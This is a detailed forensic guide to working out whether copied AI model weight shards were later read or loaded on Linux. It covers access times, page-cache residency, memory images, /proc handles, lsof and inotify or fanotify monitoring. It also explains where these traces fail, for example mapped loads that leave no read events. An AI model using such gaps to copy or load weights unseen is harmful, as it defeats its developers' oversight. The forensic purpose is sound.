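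The Linux Standard Base is a specification meant to keep Linux distributions compatible. One of its chapters, Linux Foundation's *Optional Mandatory Behaviors*, exempts systems from the older POSIX requirement to update a file's access time at every access. Compliance with the standard is therefore weak evidence of which reads a particular Linux machine recorded.

On FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, mapping a file used to leave its access time unchanged. In *cvs commit*, Spinellis (2005) added an access-time update after each mmap operation, citing the POSIX rule. Before this change, copying a file with cp did not update the original's access time, so a copy would not have left even its usual trace on the first machine.

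The fix did not reach every filesystem. In a March discussion on the mailing lists of FreeBSD (2026), a developer wrote that only UFS, FreeBSD's traditional filesystem, had the necessary code, and considered its absence from ZFS, a filesystem common on storage servers, a bug. So on a FreeBSD machine with ZFS, a program may be able to map and load every shard without changing an access time, even if access time updates are turned on. The amended inference above should not be applied there, because it depends on the kernel checking each new mapping.

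The discussion began with a different problem. Rick Macklem had changed FreeBSD's network file code so that copying a file with the system call copy_file_range would try to update the original's access time. This failed for files in ZFS snapshots, which are read-only, so copying a file from a snapshot leaves no new access time on the original.

### How common loaders fetch weights

In the safetensors documentation, Hugging Face's *Numpy API* and *Tensorflow API* both list "mmap" (memory mapping) as the default for the load_file function and "pread" as the alternative. With pread, the program uses ordinary read requests at chosen positions in the file. An investigator who knows only that a program used safetensors can't tell which method it used, though mapping is more likely.

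PyTorch, a software library for building and running models, has its own file format and the opposite default. According to PyTorch's *torch.load*, the function normally copies the weights from disk into main memory, then moves them to the graphics processor if necessary. If the caller sets the mmap option, PyTorch maps the file and fetches the weights when the program accesses them.

The server's settings also affect how weights are read. By default, vLLM loads safetensors files through mappings, but it first reads them into the page cache if it detects that they are on NFS network storage and would fit within 90% of available memory. An operator can also choose "eager", which reads each whole file into main memory before loading, or "prefetch", which fills the page cache on any kind of storage. An earlier version of the vLLM documentation gives plain mapping, called "lazy", as the default,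 so the investigator needs the installed version as well as the command that started the server.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has mapped its model files by default since 2023 and has an option to turn this off. It can compute directly from the mapping when the weights stay in main memory, so its mapping may last as long as the program runs. Its loading code changes often, and the default of the installed version is worth checking.

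Operators of large clusters have a reason to avoid mapping. NVIDIA's *fast model loading* says that the default safetensors loader makes small reads in a single stream, which leaves most of a parallel filesystem's bandwidth unused. NVIDIA recommends vLLM's runai_streamer option, which reads large blocks with many threads. Mapped loading may therefore be more common on a single server with a local disk than in a data centre.

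Other loaders avoid the page cache. The instanttensor option in vLLM uses direct I/O. fastsafetensors can transfer weights from storage to the graphics processor without first placing them in main memory. According to Foundation Model Stack's *fastsafetensors*, this is not possible with ROCm, AMD's software for graphics processors, so the loader uses an ordinary mode there. An investigator cannot tell from the general kernel code how a direct transfer to the graphics processor affects the access time, because the processor maker's own driver does part of the work. The investigator would have to test it with the same driver and filesystem.

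The table shows what each method should do on a local Linux filesystem, except in the NFS row. "D" marks entries from documentation, and "I" marks those inferred from the kernel source or the loading method. The method listed for llama.cpp is its long-standing default and has neither mark. "One check" and "check per request" refer to the access time, which changes only if the mount option allows it.

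| Loader and setting | Method | Access time | Page cache | Handles and mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors, default | Mapping (D) | One check, at mapping (I) | Fetched pages and some neighbours (I) | Mapping during load; handle can close early (D) |
| safetensors, pread | Read requests (D) | Check per request (I) | Pages read (I) | Handle during load (I) |
| PyTorch, default | Copy to main memory (D) | Check per request (I) | Pages read (I) | Handle during load (I) |
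| PyTorch, mmap option | Mapping (D) | One check, at mapping (I) | Fetched pages and some neighbours (I) | Mapping while the program uses the mapped weights (I) |
| llama.cpp, usual default | Mapping | One check, at mapping (I) | Fetched pages and some neighbours (I) | Mapping, possibly until exit (I) |
| vLLM, default, local disk | Mapping (D) | One check, at mapping (I) | Fetched pages and some neighbours (I) | Mapping during load (I) |
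| vLLM, default, NFS with enough memory | Prefetch, then mapping (D) | Depends on the storage server (I) | Whole files (D) | Handle, then mapping (I) |
| vLLM, eager | Whole file into main memory (D) | Check per request (I) | Pages read (I) | Handle during load (I) |
| vLLM, instanttensor | Direct I/O (D) | Check before each transfer (I) | No new pages (I) | Handle during load (I) |
| vLLM, ipc_cache | Weights from another process (D) | No check at restart (I) | No new pages (I) | None on the shards (I) |

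Loading a file through a memory mapping causes one access-time check if the file is on a local disk, but may cause many on the storage server if the file is loaded over NFS. When a program on an NFS client touches a page that is not in the client's cache, the client sends a read request to the server. If the server runs Linux, it should treat each request as an ordinary read of its own file and check the access time.

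The ipc_cache option is the clearest case of a load with no file access. A separate background process reads the weights once and keeps them in the graphics processor's memory. When the inference server restarts, it attaches to those weights instead of reading the shards. A server that started on Thursday could therefore have the model loaded without ever having opened a shard. The background process did read the files, perhaps on Monday, but an investigator who looked only at the server would miss that.

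The vLLM documentation lists two more loading options that can mislead. With "dummy", the server fills the model with random numbers, which is useful for measuring speed. It runs and occupies the expected amount of memory without having read any weights. With "npcache", vLLM loads weights in the PyTorch format and stores a second version to make loading faster. Later loads may use that version, so the timestamps of both it and the original files matter.

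Loaders also don't have to read every shard in full. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives an example of loading only part of a tensor when a model is split across several graphics processors. On a machine running half of the model, mapping all 30 shards can update all 30 access times, even though the machine needs only about half of the bytes.

### A mixture-of-experts model run from a mapping

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks of weights called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If the server copies the whole model to graphics processors, it reads every expert, because the router's choices aren't known in advance. If it instead computes directly from a mapping, it touches an expert's pages only when the router chooses that expert.

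Suppose the 140 GB of weights belong to a model with 128 experts in each layer, and the router chooses 8 of them for each token. If it chooses at random and independently for each token, the chance that a particular expert remains unused after n tokens is roughly (1 − 8/128)ⁿ, or (15/16)ⁿ.

| Tokens processed | Share of experts never used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 50 | 4% |
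| 100 | 0.2% |

If experts make up 90% of the weights, a greeting and short reply totalling 20 tokens would leave about 35 GB untouched. Real routers favour some experts for some kinds of text rather than choosing at random, so a server that handles only one kind of request may leave experts unused for much longer than the table suggests.

The access times do not show which weights went unread. The server maps each shard as a whole, so the kernel makes the same check for a shard with heavily used experts as for one whose experts the router never selected.

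The page cache could in principle show which parts the server touched, but it also holds pages that the server didn't touch. When a page is missing from the cache, the kernel's page-fault code normally reads a window of pages around it, and the read-ahead setting that controls this is commonly 128 KB. The stored pieces of an expert are often several megabytes long, so most of an unused expert would still be missing from the cache.

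Program settings can make this pattern sharper or remove it. If the program marks the mapping for random access, the kernel doesn't read the surrounding pages. The kernel also stops reading surrounding pages for a file after about 100 more misses than hits. If the program requests huge pages, the kernel may fetch 4 MB at a time on a typical PC or server, enough to include part of a neighbouring expert. With MAP_POPULATE, the kernel tries to fetch the entire file in advance, so the cache no longer shows which experts the router chose.

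An entry in the server's page table also does not prove that the server touched that page. When the server touches one page, the kernel may add nearby pages to the table if they are already in the cache, which avoids later page faults. The model may also have run even if a quarter of the file is in neither the page table nor the cache. The missing pages could belong to experts that the router never chose, or the kernel may have removed them from memory after the server used them.

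## What the page cache retains after a copy or a read

The kernel's rules for updating access times do not affect the page cache. A backup program that opens a shard with O_NOATIME does not update the access time, but its reads still put the shard's contents in memory. The cache can therefore reveal reads that the timestamps do not record. However, copying a file puts the same contents in the cache, so their presence alone does not show that the copied file was later read.

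### How file pages enter and leave the cache

The 140 GB of weights fill about 34.2 million pages of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each. Each cached page belongs to one inode and one position in the file, so a copy has its own cached pages even when it is on the same disk as the original. Two hard links to the same file share one set of cached pages.

File contents enter the cache in four ways:

- **Writes.** The pages that a copying program fills are dirty until the kernel saves their contents to disk, usually within a minute or so. They then stay in memory as clean pages.
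- **Read requests.** If the page is not in the cache, the kernel fetches it from the disk. It often fetches the pages after it too, in case the program wants them next. This is called readahead.
- **Page faults.** When a program touches a missing page of a mapped file, the kernel normally fetches a window of pages around it.
- **Prefetching.** A program can request that the kernel fetch part or all of a file in advance.

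The kernel most often evicts cached pages because programs need the memory, and it prefers to evict pages that no program has used recently. It can discard a clean page immediately because the disk holds the same data, but it has to write a dirty page to disk first. A memory limit on a container can cause eviction even when the machine has plenty of memory. For example, a copying job limited to 8 GB leaves at most about 8 GB of the copy in the cache, even on a 256 GB machine.

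An administrator can also tell the kernel to drop clean pages, which people often do before timing how fast a model loads from disk. Some backup programs ask the kernel to drop each file's pages after reading it. Deleting a shard discards its pages once no program has it open or mapped. Unmounting a filesystem removes the pages of all its files, and restarting the machine empties the whole cache. Restarting a container does neither, because containers share the host's kernel and its cache.

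Transfers that use direct I/O normally leave no pages in the cache. In version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, a direct write also removes any cached pages for the part of the file it overwrites, so a copying tool that writes this way should leave nothing in the cache. On Btrfs, however, compressed data can cut a direct read short, and the kernel then finishes the read through the cache. Version 6.19 also supports a newer kind of read, in which the kernel drops the pages it fetched for the read as soon as it has passed their contents to the program.

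### Measuring residency on a live system

A page is resident if it is in memory. Linux has two system calls that report residency, mincore and cachestat, and a command, fincore, that uses them.

| Tool | What it reports | Result for a user without sufficient rights |
|---|---|---|
| mincore | Resident or not, for each page of a mapped file | Every page appears resident |
| cachestat, from Linux 6.5 | Five totals for a chosen part of a file | An error, on kernels with a 2025 fix |
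| fincore | Totals for each file | Depends on which call it uses |

To use mincore, a program maps the shard and passes the kernel the range of addresses to check. The kernel fills in an array with one entry per page, showing whether that page is in the cache. This includes pages that any program brought into the cache, so an investigator can learn from a new mapping of the shard. The Linux man-pages' *mincore(2)* warns that the result is a snapshot that may be out of date by the time the program receives it.

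The cachestat call needs only an open file. According to the Linux man-pages' *cachestat(2)* (2025), it counts cached pages, dirty pages, pages the kernel has marked for writing to disk, evicted pages and recently evicted pages. It returns only totals, but an investigator can map which parts of a shard are cached by querying it in small ranges. A page counts as recently evicted if the kernel would treat its return to the cache as a sign of active use under memory pressure, so the term does not refer to a fixed period.

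Kernel developers restricted mincore and cachestat because the calls let one user find out which parts of shared files other users' programs were using. Since 2019, mincore has given real answers only for files that the calling process could open for writing, and it reports every page of other files as resident (Linux kernel, *mm/mincore.c*, 2019). Babka (2019), a kernel developer, considered a false "resident" safer for existing programs than a false "not resident". The first version of cachestat had no equivalent check. Torvalds (2025, *cachestat*) added one that limits the call to the file's owner, anyone with write permission and sufficiently privileged users. The US government's vulnerability database lists the missing check as a flaw (NVD, *CVE-2025-21691 Detail*).

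These limits can produce false evidence of a read. According to Arch Linux's manual page *FINCORE(1)*, fincore uses cachestat if the kernel has it and mincore otherwise. On a kernel older than 6.5, an investigator using an ordinary account without write permission would see all 30 shards reported as fully resident, whatever was in memory. That result would be obviously wrong on a machine with 64 GB of memory but plausible on one with 256 GB. Running fincore as root avoids the problem, and the `--cachestat` option makes it fail instead of using mincore.

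The fallback has to map each shard, so a residency check on an older kernel can also overwrite an access time that the investigator has not yet saved.

### What a memory image adds

A memory image is a copy of a machine's main memory. An investigator can search it for cached files long after the machine has shut down, and can both count the cached pages and recover their contents.

The Volatility Foundation's *volatility3.plugins.linux.pagecache module* documents three page cache plugins for Volatility 3, a widely used open-source program for analysing memory images. `Files` lists the files whose inodes it finds in memory, with each file's path, size in pages, number of cached pages and three timestamps. `InodePages` lists the cached pages of one file and can save their contents. `RecoverFs` saves all the cached files it can recover to a compressed archive.

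The timestamps that Files reports come from the kernel's in-memory copy of the inode, so they include access times that lazytime has not yet written to disk. In the earlier lazytime example, a memory image taken just before the power cut would have shown the Tuesday load that the disk image did not contain. RecoverFs replaces the timestamps of the files in its archive with the time at which the investigator ran it.

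A recovered shard can look more complete than it is. In the Volatility Foundation's *Source code for volatility3.plugins.linux.pagecache* (2024), InodePages creates an output file as long as the original, then writes each cached page at its original position, so the missing parts read as zeros. A 4.7 GB shard with only 128 KB in memory therefore produces a file with a nominal size of 4.7 GB. The checksum of an incomplete shard will almost certainly not match the original's, but an investigator can still compare the recovered pages with the same positions in a known copy of the weights. A match would confirm which model the pages came from, even if nobody can decrypt the disk.

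For each page, InodePages gives its memory addresses, its position in the file and its state flags. None of these fields contains a time or a process name. The flags might help to distinguish pages that a program read from pages that only readahead fetched. In the Linux 6.19 source, an ordinary read marks pages as accessed when it passes their contents to the program, whereas readahead alone passes nothing to the program. However, the kernel also changes these marks when it chooses pages to evict, and some filesystems may set them during writes. An investigator would need to test the same kernel and filesystem before relying on the flags.

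The Volatility Foundation's *Announcing the Official Parity Release of Volatility 3!* (2025) says the software aims to support Linux from version 2.6.18 to the latest release, though kernel changes sometimes break that support. Support for ARM processors was still in development, with no release date. The 2024 code for recovering cached files accepts only images from 32-bit and 64-bit Intel-type systems, so a server with ARM processors may need other software. Volatility also needs a symbol file that matches the machine's exact kernel and describes how that kernel arranges its data in memory.

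### Resident pages without a read

Suppose the second machine has 256 GB of memory and runs little else. At noon on Friday, fincore shows all 34.2 million pages of the copy as resident. The checksum and the three loads in the earlier timeline could have left the cache in this state, but so could the copying alone, even if no program had touched the shards since Monday morning.

After the kernel writes a dirty page to disk, the page remains in the cache as a clean page with the same contents as one that a program has read. A high count of dirty pages suggests recent writing, but four days after the copying the investigator should expect a count of zero whether or not a program has read the copy. If the machine has stayed on since the copying and has enough memory for the whole copy, finding all of it in the cache is therefore very weak evidence of a read.

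With 64 GB of memory, the machine can cache at most 46% of the copy, or about 15.6 million pages. Manufacturers usually count memory in binary units, which raises the limit to 49%. The kernel and other programs also need memory, so the true maximum is lower. If someone copies the shards in numerical order, the cache will probably end up with most of the last 13 or so. An inference server that reads them in the same order will leave roughly the same shards in the cache, so a partly cached copy doesn't show whether the shards were copied or loaded either.

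Readahead and its equivalent for mappings make it harder to estimate how much of a file a program read. With the common setting of 128 KB, the window around a page fault is 32 pages. In Linux 6.19, it normally covers the touched page, the 16 pages before it and the 15 after it. The program has used only one of these pages, and the kernel fetched the other 31 in case they were needed. In principle, a program could leave a whole shard resident by touching one page in every 32, or about 3% of its pages, though the kernel's limit on misses may stop the extra fetching before then.

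The position of cached pages around a tensor can occasionally indicate how a program accessed it. Ordinary readahead fetches pages only forwards from the requested position, so if an isolated group of cached pages begins 16 pages before the start of a tensor, a program probably accessed that tensor through a mapping. This inference works only if the copying has left no cached pages nearby and the investigator knows the readahead setting.

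Readahead loads pages that no program requested, but only when a program reads or touches the file. If the cache was empty and 32 pages of a shard are now resident, readahead may have loaded all but one of them, but some program must have read or touched that shard.

### Missing pages after a read

Likewise, an empty cache does not prove that nobody read the copy. Once an inference server has moved the weights to its graphics processors, it no longer needs the cached pages, and the kernel can evict them while the model continues to answer requests. On the 64 GB machine, more than half of the copy would already be missing from the cache when loading finished. Loaders that use direct I/O may leave no pages in the cache at all. After a restart at 03:00 on Wednesday, the cache holds no evidence of reads on Monday or Tuesday.

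When the kernel evicts a file page because memory is short, it can leave a small marker in the page's place. Cachestat reports the number of these markers as the evicted-page count. A count above zero shows that the file had pages in the cache at some point since the last restart, but the copying may have put them there.

A count of zero is much weaker evidence. The Linux kernel can remove a page without leaving a marker, and a comment in its source describes how it reclaims existing markers under memory pressure. A busy machine could therefore read the entire copy, evict it from the cache and later discard the markers.

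### Patterns that narrow the explanations

Residency is much more informative if the machine restarted after the copying, because a restart removes the pages that the copying left in the cache. If the machine restarted at 03:00 on Wednesday and all 30 shards are resident on Friday, some program fetched them after the restart. Unmounting and remounting the filesystem does the same for its files. A command from the Volatility Foundation can extract the restart time from a memory image.

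The table lists what an investigator might then find on a machine with enough memory for the whole copy.

| Pattern after the restart | A likely explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All pages of every shard | A program read or prefetched the whole copy | Someone wrote the files again |
| About the first 128 KB of every shard | A tool read the headers through mappings | A full load by direct I/O after reading the headers; a full read followed by eviction |
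| Long stretches that match half of each large tensor | A server loaded its share of a model split over two machines | An interrupted read or partial eviction that happened to leave this pattern |
| No pages, but a positive evicted count | The kernel cached pages and then evicted them | Someone wrote the files again |
| No pages and an evicted count of zero | No program read the copy | Direct I/O; an explicit drop; lost eviction markers |

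Finding every page of the files in the cache does not establish that a server loaded them, because computing a checksum or making a backup can also leave every page resident. A later modification or change time may show that someone wrote the files again. Finding only certain stretches resident is more specific evidence of loading, since a checksum or backup normally reads whole files, whereas a server may need only certain parts of certain tensors. The investigator can compare those stretches with the tensors listed in each shard's header.

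Some copying methods make a restart unnecessary. If the copying tool wrote with direct I/O, pages that are resident later probably come from a read. The same is true of a clone on Btrfs or XFS, which shares the original's disk blocks, so the kernel does not write the contents again. A clone has its own inode, so it starts with no cached pages. A clone must be on the same filesystem as its source, so the copy on the second machine could not be a clone of the original, though it could be a clone of an earlier copy there.

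A copying job's memory limit can help in the same way. If logs show that the job ran in a container limited to 8 GB, and all 140 GB are later resident, the copying cannot account for most of the pages.

A single residency measurement doesn't show when the pages were loaded, but two measurements can narrow it to an interval. If fincore shows 5% of the copy in memory on Thursday and 95% on Friday, and the modification times have not changed, a program fetched most of the copy between the two checks. Few machines record residency for individual files, so the investigator usually has to take both measurements, which then cover only activity after the discovery.

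Access times can help explain why pages are resident. Suppose all the shards are in memory on Friday, after the Wednesday restart, but their access times are still Monday 10:20. Under relatime, an ordinary load after the restart would have updated those times, so the combination points to a backup that opened the files with O_NOATIME or a program that only requested prefetching. But if the shards are on a noatime mount or in the lower layer of an overlay, an ordinary load would also leave the access times unchanged.

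## Open file handles and mappings in running processes

On a machine that is still running, the /proc directory can often show which program read a shard, which access times and cached pages cannot. A disk image contains none of this evidence, because the kernel generates /proc while it runs.

/proc has a subdirectory for each running process, named after its process ID (PID). Bowden, Bauer and colleagues describe these subdirectories in *The /proc Filesystem* (1999), a kernel document that developers still update. Five entries in each subdirectory matter most here.

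| Entry | What it can establish about a shard | When the evidence disappears |
|---|---|---|
| fd | Some program opened it, and this process still has it open | The process closes the handle or ends |
| fdinfo | How far an ordinary sequential read has got | The process closes the handle or ends |
| maps | Some program opened it, and this process has it mapped | The process removes the mapping or ends |
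| smaps | Usually, that this process read some of its bytes | The kernel evicts the pages, or the mapping goes |
| io | How much the process has read from all files together | The process ends |

None of them can establish that the process loaded the weights.

The investigator should look as root on the host system. An ordinary user can't normally list the open files of another user's processes, and an administrator can hide those processes with the /proc mount option hidepid. Inside a container, /proc normally lists only that container's processes. Finding nothing as an ordinary user or from inside a container is therefore weak evidence that no process has the files open.

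### What a handle records

The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)* describes `fd` as a set of symbolic links, one for each open handle, that point to the files. `fdinfo` also has an entry for each handle. According to *proc_pid_fdinfo(5)*, each entry's `pos` field is the file offset, where the next sequential read would begin.

An offset above zero usually means that a program has read that far, although a program can also move the offset without reading anything. An offset of zero is weaker evidence that nobody has read the file, because the pread method that safetensors offers reads from the position given in each request and leaves the offset unchanged.

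The `flags` field shows whether the process opened the file for reading or writing, which distinguishes a program still writing the copy from one reading it. It also shows whether the handle uses O_NOATIME or direct I/O, so an investigator can see why a backup program is reading the shards without updating their access times. The `mnt_id` field identifies the mount, whose options are listed in the /proc file `mountinfo`. If the filesystem is mounted in two places, the investigator can use this field to find which access-time rules apply to reads through the handle.

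### Three states of a loading server

Suppose the second machine restarted at 03:00 on Wednesday, which emptied its page cache, and an inference server with PID 4182 starts on Thursday. The server opens each shard, maps it, closes the handle, copies the weights to a graphics processor and removes the mapping. The three listings below, which are invented and shortened, show what an investigator might see at different moments.

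At first, the server has a handle on the first shard and has read nothing from it:

```
/proc/4182/fd
  9 -> /srv/copy/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
/proc/4182/fdinfo/9
  pos:     0
  flags:   02100000
  mnt_id:  29
  ino:     786451
/proc/4182/maps
  (no line for this shard)
/proc/4182/io
  rchar:       46902118
  read_bytes:  688128000
```

This proves that a program opened the shard. It is consistent with the program never having read the shard, but doesn't prove that, because `pread` reads data without moving the file offset. The `rchar` counter, which totals the bytes returned by ordinary read requests, shows that the server has read at most 47 MB that way from all files, or about 1% of the size of this shard.

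A little later, the server has closed the handle but still has the shard mapped:

```
/proc/4182/fd
  (no entry for this shard)
/proc/4182/smaps
  7f1200000000-7f1316000000 r--p 00000000 08:02 786451
      /srv/copy/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
  Size:        4554752 kB
  Rss:         3072000 kB
  Referenced:  3072000 kB
  Anonymous:         0 kB
```

An investigator who checked only fd would wrongly conclude that the server had finished with the shard. The first line of the smaps entry, which also appears in maps, gives the address range, permissions, starting position in the file, device, inode number and path. Here the mapping covers the whole shard, and about two-thirds of it is resident in memory.

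Once loading finishes, both the handles and the mappings are gone:

```
/proc/4182/fd
  14 -> /dev/nvidia0
  (no entry for any shard)
/proc/4182/maps
  (no line for any shard)
/proc/4182/io
  rchar:       48211904
  read_bytes:  140612034560
```

The server can answer requests in this state, so missing handles and mappings are no evidence that a process isn't using the weights. The handle on /dev/nvidia0 shows that the server has opened a graphics processor, but not what data it has put there. The `read_bytes` counter shows that the process made the kernel fetch about 140 GB from storage, close to the size of the copy, but not which files the data came from.

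A program that copies the weights into main memory also ends up with no open handle to the shards and no mapping of them. Its maps file contains large regions with no path. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_maps(5)* calls these anonymous mappings and warns that there is no easy way to trace them to their source. A region almost exactly as large as a shard would suggest that the program had loaded that shard, but many loaders allocate memory by tensor rather than by file.

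### Resident size as evidence of touching

In smaps, `Size` is the length of the mapping and `Rss`, the resident set size, is how much of it is in memory and in the process's page table. Rss is more useful than fincore's residency figures, because pages that the copying left in the cache do not by themselves add to the Rss of a server that maps the shard later. An Rss above zero usually means the process touched the mapping. The main exception is a mapping made with MAP_POPULATE.

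How much of the shard the process touched is harder to determine, because the kernel also adds nearby cached pages to the page table. Shutemov introduced this behaviour. In Stoakes's later revision of the code, the default window is 65,536 bytes, or 16 pages. If the whole shard is in the cache, a program could raise its Rss to the full 4.7 GB by touching 71,168 of the shard's 1.14 million pages, about 6%.

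Rss became a less precise measure in Linux 6.18. The kernel can manage neighbouring cached pages as one unit, called a folio, of up to 2 MB on a typical PC or server. Shutsemau's *mm/fault* (2025) made a page fault add the entire folio to the page table where possible, and Shutsemau's *mm/filemap* (2025) did the same when the kernel adds nearby pages from the cache. A later fix, described in the Linux kernel's *mm/memory*, stopped the kernel from adding pages beyond the end of the file. If the whole shard were cached in 2 MB folios, touching 2,224 pages, about 0.2% of the total, could make all of it resident.

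The older code had added a single page in some of these cases to avoid inflating Rss. Shutsemau objected that this changed only the accounting, because the rest of the folio was in memory anyway. That is a good reason to drop the restriction, but investigators use the accounting as evidence, so how much a given Rss proves depends on the kernel version.

Rss can also understate how much a process has read. The server with 128 GB of memory runs the 140 GB model directly from its mappings, so their total Rss can never reach the full size of the weights.

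An investigator can test whether such a server is still using its mappings. The `Referenced` field in smaps gives the amount of memory marked as accessed, and root can clear these marks by writing to the process's `clear_refs` file in /proc. If `Referenced` is near zero just after clearing but has risen to several gigabytes one minute later, something used those pages in between. It was probably the server, as long as no other program was reading the same shards. Clearing the marks changes the evidence, so the investigator should save smaps first. Some monitoring tools routinely clear the marks to measure memory use, so a low value on its own doesn't show that a mapping is idle.

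### Why read counters can miss a mapped load

The io file has two main counters for reading. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_io(5)*, `rchar` counts the bytes returned by successful read requests and similar system calls, while `read_bytes` counts the bytes fetched from storage. Bytes that a program reads through a mapping do not add to `rchar`, because a page fault is not a read request. They add to `read_bytes` only if the kernel has to fetch them from storage for that process.

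For a process that reads all 140 GB once from a local disk, the counters should increase roughly as follows:

| Method and state of the cache | rchar | read_bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests, shards not cached | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Read requests, shards already cached | 140 GB | Near zero |
| Direct I/O | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Mapping, shards not cached | Near zero | 140 GB |
| Mapping, shards already cached | Near zero | Near zero |

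The server in the listings matches the fourth row. If it had started soon after the copying on a machine with 256 GB of memory, the shards would still have been in the cache and neither counter would have increased much. The investigator could easily mistake such a server for a process that had read nothing.

Reading a mapped file from the cache would still raise the process's count of minor page faults, which need no disk access. With 64 KB windows, mapping 140 GB this way takes about 2.1 million of them. The count is in the process's stat file, but it also includes faults on the program's other memory, and large folios reduce the number needed. The count can support other evidence of a mapped load but is weak by itself.

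High counters are also ambiguous, because a process that has read 140 GB may have read different files, or one shard 30 times. Reading the counters twice while the process has a shard open or mapped at least shows the period in which the increase occurred.

### Deleted shards that are still in use

Deleting a file removes its name, but the inode and contents remain until the file has no other names and no process has it open or mapped. Suppose a clean-up job deletes the copied directory on Thursday while the server is still running the model from its mappings. On Friday, a directory listing shows no shards, but the server is still reading them and the disk has 140 GB less free space than the visible files account for.

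In `/proc/<pid>/maps`, the kernel adds "(deleted)" to the path of a mapped file that has been deleted, but a file's real name can end that way too. The mark also appears when an update tool downloads a new shard and renames it over the old one while the server still has the old one mapped. Comparing the inode number in `maps` with that of the file now at that path shows which shard the process has mapped.

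While the process runs, root can still open a deleted shard through its link in fd or, for a mapping, in the similar directory map_files. The investigator can therefore recover the inode's timestamps and the full contents, and should save the timestamps first. Once the last process using the shard ends, the filesystem can reuse its disk space.

### Finding the process with lsof

The lsof command lists the open handles and mappings of all processes, which is faster than checking each process by hand. In its FD column, `9r` means that handle 9 is open for reading, `mem` means a mapped file, and `DEL` means a deleted file that is still mapped. If the investigator gives it a shard's path, lsof looks for open files with the same device and inode number, according to the Linux man-pages' *lsof(8)*. It therefore finds a process that opened the shard under another hard link, but not one using a different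 copy.

A deleted shard has no path to search for, but lsof's `+L1` option lists open files with no remaining names. The lsof guide warns that this doesn't work for files on NFS storage. On Linux, a newer command, lsfd, does much the same job as lsof.

The default output of `lsof` shows only the first nine characters of a program's name, and many inference servers appear just as Python. The process's `cmdline` file gives the full command, which often includes the model's directory. That shows which weights someone configured the server to use, but not that they loaded successfully.

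Running lsof or reading these /proc files does not read the contents of the shards, so this search does not change their access times. lsof can repeat the search automatically, every 15 seconds by default, but a fast program can open, read and close a 4.7 GB shard between two searches.

### After the process ends

When a process ends, its /proc directory disappears. Information about its handles, mappings and counters is then lost unless somebody had already logged or saved it. An investigator who terminates a suspicious server before saving its /proc files destroys the most direct link between a program and the shards. A memory image taken before termination preserves the kernel records behind those files, although extracting them takes more work.

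Some traces can survive in related processes. A child process may have inherited a handle or mapping from a parent that has since ended. A parent's io counters also include those of its "waited-for children", meaning child processes that have ended and whose exit status the parent has collected. Suppose someone opens a terminal session on Monday, runs a checksum of all 30 shards and leaves the session open. If the machine hasn't restarted, the shell will still have at least 140 GB in its rchar total on Friday, even though the shell itself never read a shard. The total doesn't identify the files, the time they were read or the command that read them.

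## Records from inotify, fanotify and audit rules

A process's entries in /proc disappear when it ends, but Linux has three facilities that can leave a longer-lasting record of file activity. Through inotify and fanotify, the kernel reports events, such as the opening of a file, to programs that have registered to receive them. The audit system logs system calls that match an administrator's rules. All three record only what someone has set them up to record, so an investigator who starts using them after a suspected copy will learn almost nothing about earlier file activity.

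### Coverage of the copy

Inotify and fanotify share the kernel code that decides whether to report an event. When a program opens or reads a file, this code looks for marks (requests to monitor something) on the file's inode, its parent directory, the mount through which the program reached the file and the whole filesystem. If no mark covers that kind of event, the kernel records nothing. A comment in the code describes this as "the likely case of nobody watching this path".

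A copy does not inherit the original's marks. Suppose the model's developer monitors the 30 original shards on the first machine. At 10:00 on Monday, the monitoring program receives events showing that something opened and read all of them, which helps to date the copying. It receives no events for the copy, which has its own inodes on another machine. It would also receive none for a copy in a different directory of the first machine, unless someone had configured it to monitor that directory too.

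Records of the copy being read therefore depend on the monitoring that was in place on the second machine. Suppose the copy is in /srv/copy and everything under /srv is on one filesystem, mounted at /srv.

| Set-up before the read | Would it report an ordinary read of a copied shard? |
|---|---|
| Inotify watch on /srv | No, because the watch does not extend to subdirectories |
| Inotify watch on /srv/copy | Yes |
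| Fanotify mark on the mount at /srv | Yes, if the program reaches the shard through that mount |
| Fanotify mark on the filesystem | Yes, through any mount on that machine |
| Audit rule for reading under /srv | It would log the opening, but not the read |
| Audit rule for reading under /srv/models | No |

Few administrators monitor a directory they don't expect to exist, so a set-up that covers a whole mount or filesystem is the most likely to have detected a read. Antivirus software is the usual reason for such a set-up. It typically monitors an entire mount, according to Goldstein's *fsnotify*, a change to the kernel's notification code. The software may not log files it classifies as harmless, so the investigator has to find out what it recorded as well as what it could detect.

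On a live system, the investigator can check what a listener covers. Its `fdinfo` entry in /proc shows its inotify watches or fanotify marks, and `auditctl -l` lists the audit rules. Both show the current set-up, which may differ from Monday's. Watches and marks vanish when the listening program ends, so its start time also matters.

A watch on a single shard is attached to its inode, so it does not cover a new shard that a download tool renames over the old one. The watch continues if someone overwrites the old shard with cp, because the inode stays the same. A watch on the directory covers the shard in both cases.

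### What inotify reports for a read and for a mapped load

According to the Linux manual page *inotify(7)*, a program can ask for these events, among others:

- **IN_OPEN:** a program opened the file.
- **IN_ACCESS:** a program read from the file, for example with an ordinary read request.
- **IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE:** a program closed a file that it had not opened for writing.
- **IN_CLOSE_WRITE:** a program closed a file that it had opened for writing, as a copying tool does when it finishes.

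According to the same manual, inotify does not report accesses through a memory mapping. The table shows what a watch on a finished 4.7 GB shard should report for a server that reads the shard in 1 MB requests, a server that maps it, and a script that only checks whether it can open the file.

| Step | Ordinary read | Mapped load | Open without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the shard | IN_OPEN | IN_OPEN | IN_OPEN |
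| Create the mapping | Does not apply | No event | Does not apply |
| Fetch the weights | IN_ACCESS, up to about 4,700 times | No event | Does not apply |
| Close the handle | IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE | No event yet | IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE |
| Remove the mapping | Does not apply | IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE | Does not apply |

A memory-mapped load and a permission check both produce IN_OPEN followed by IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE, with no IN_ACCESS event. Several common loaders map files by default, so a shard may have been used even if the log contains no IN_ACCESS event for it.

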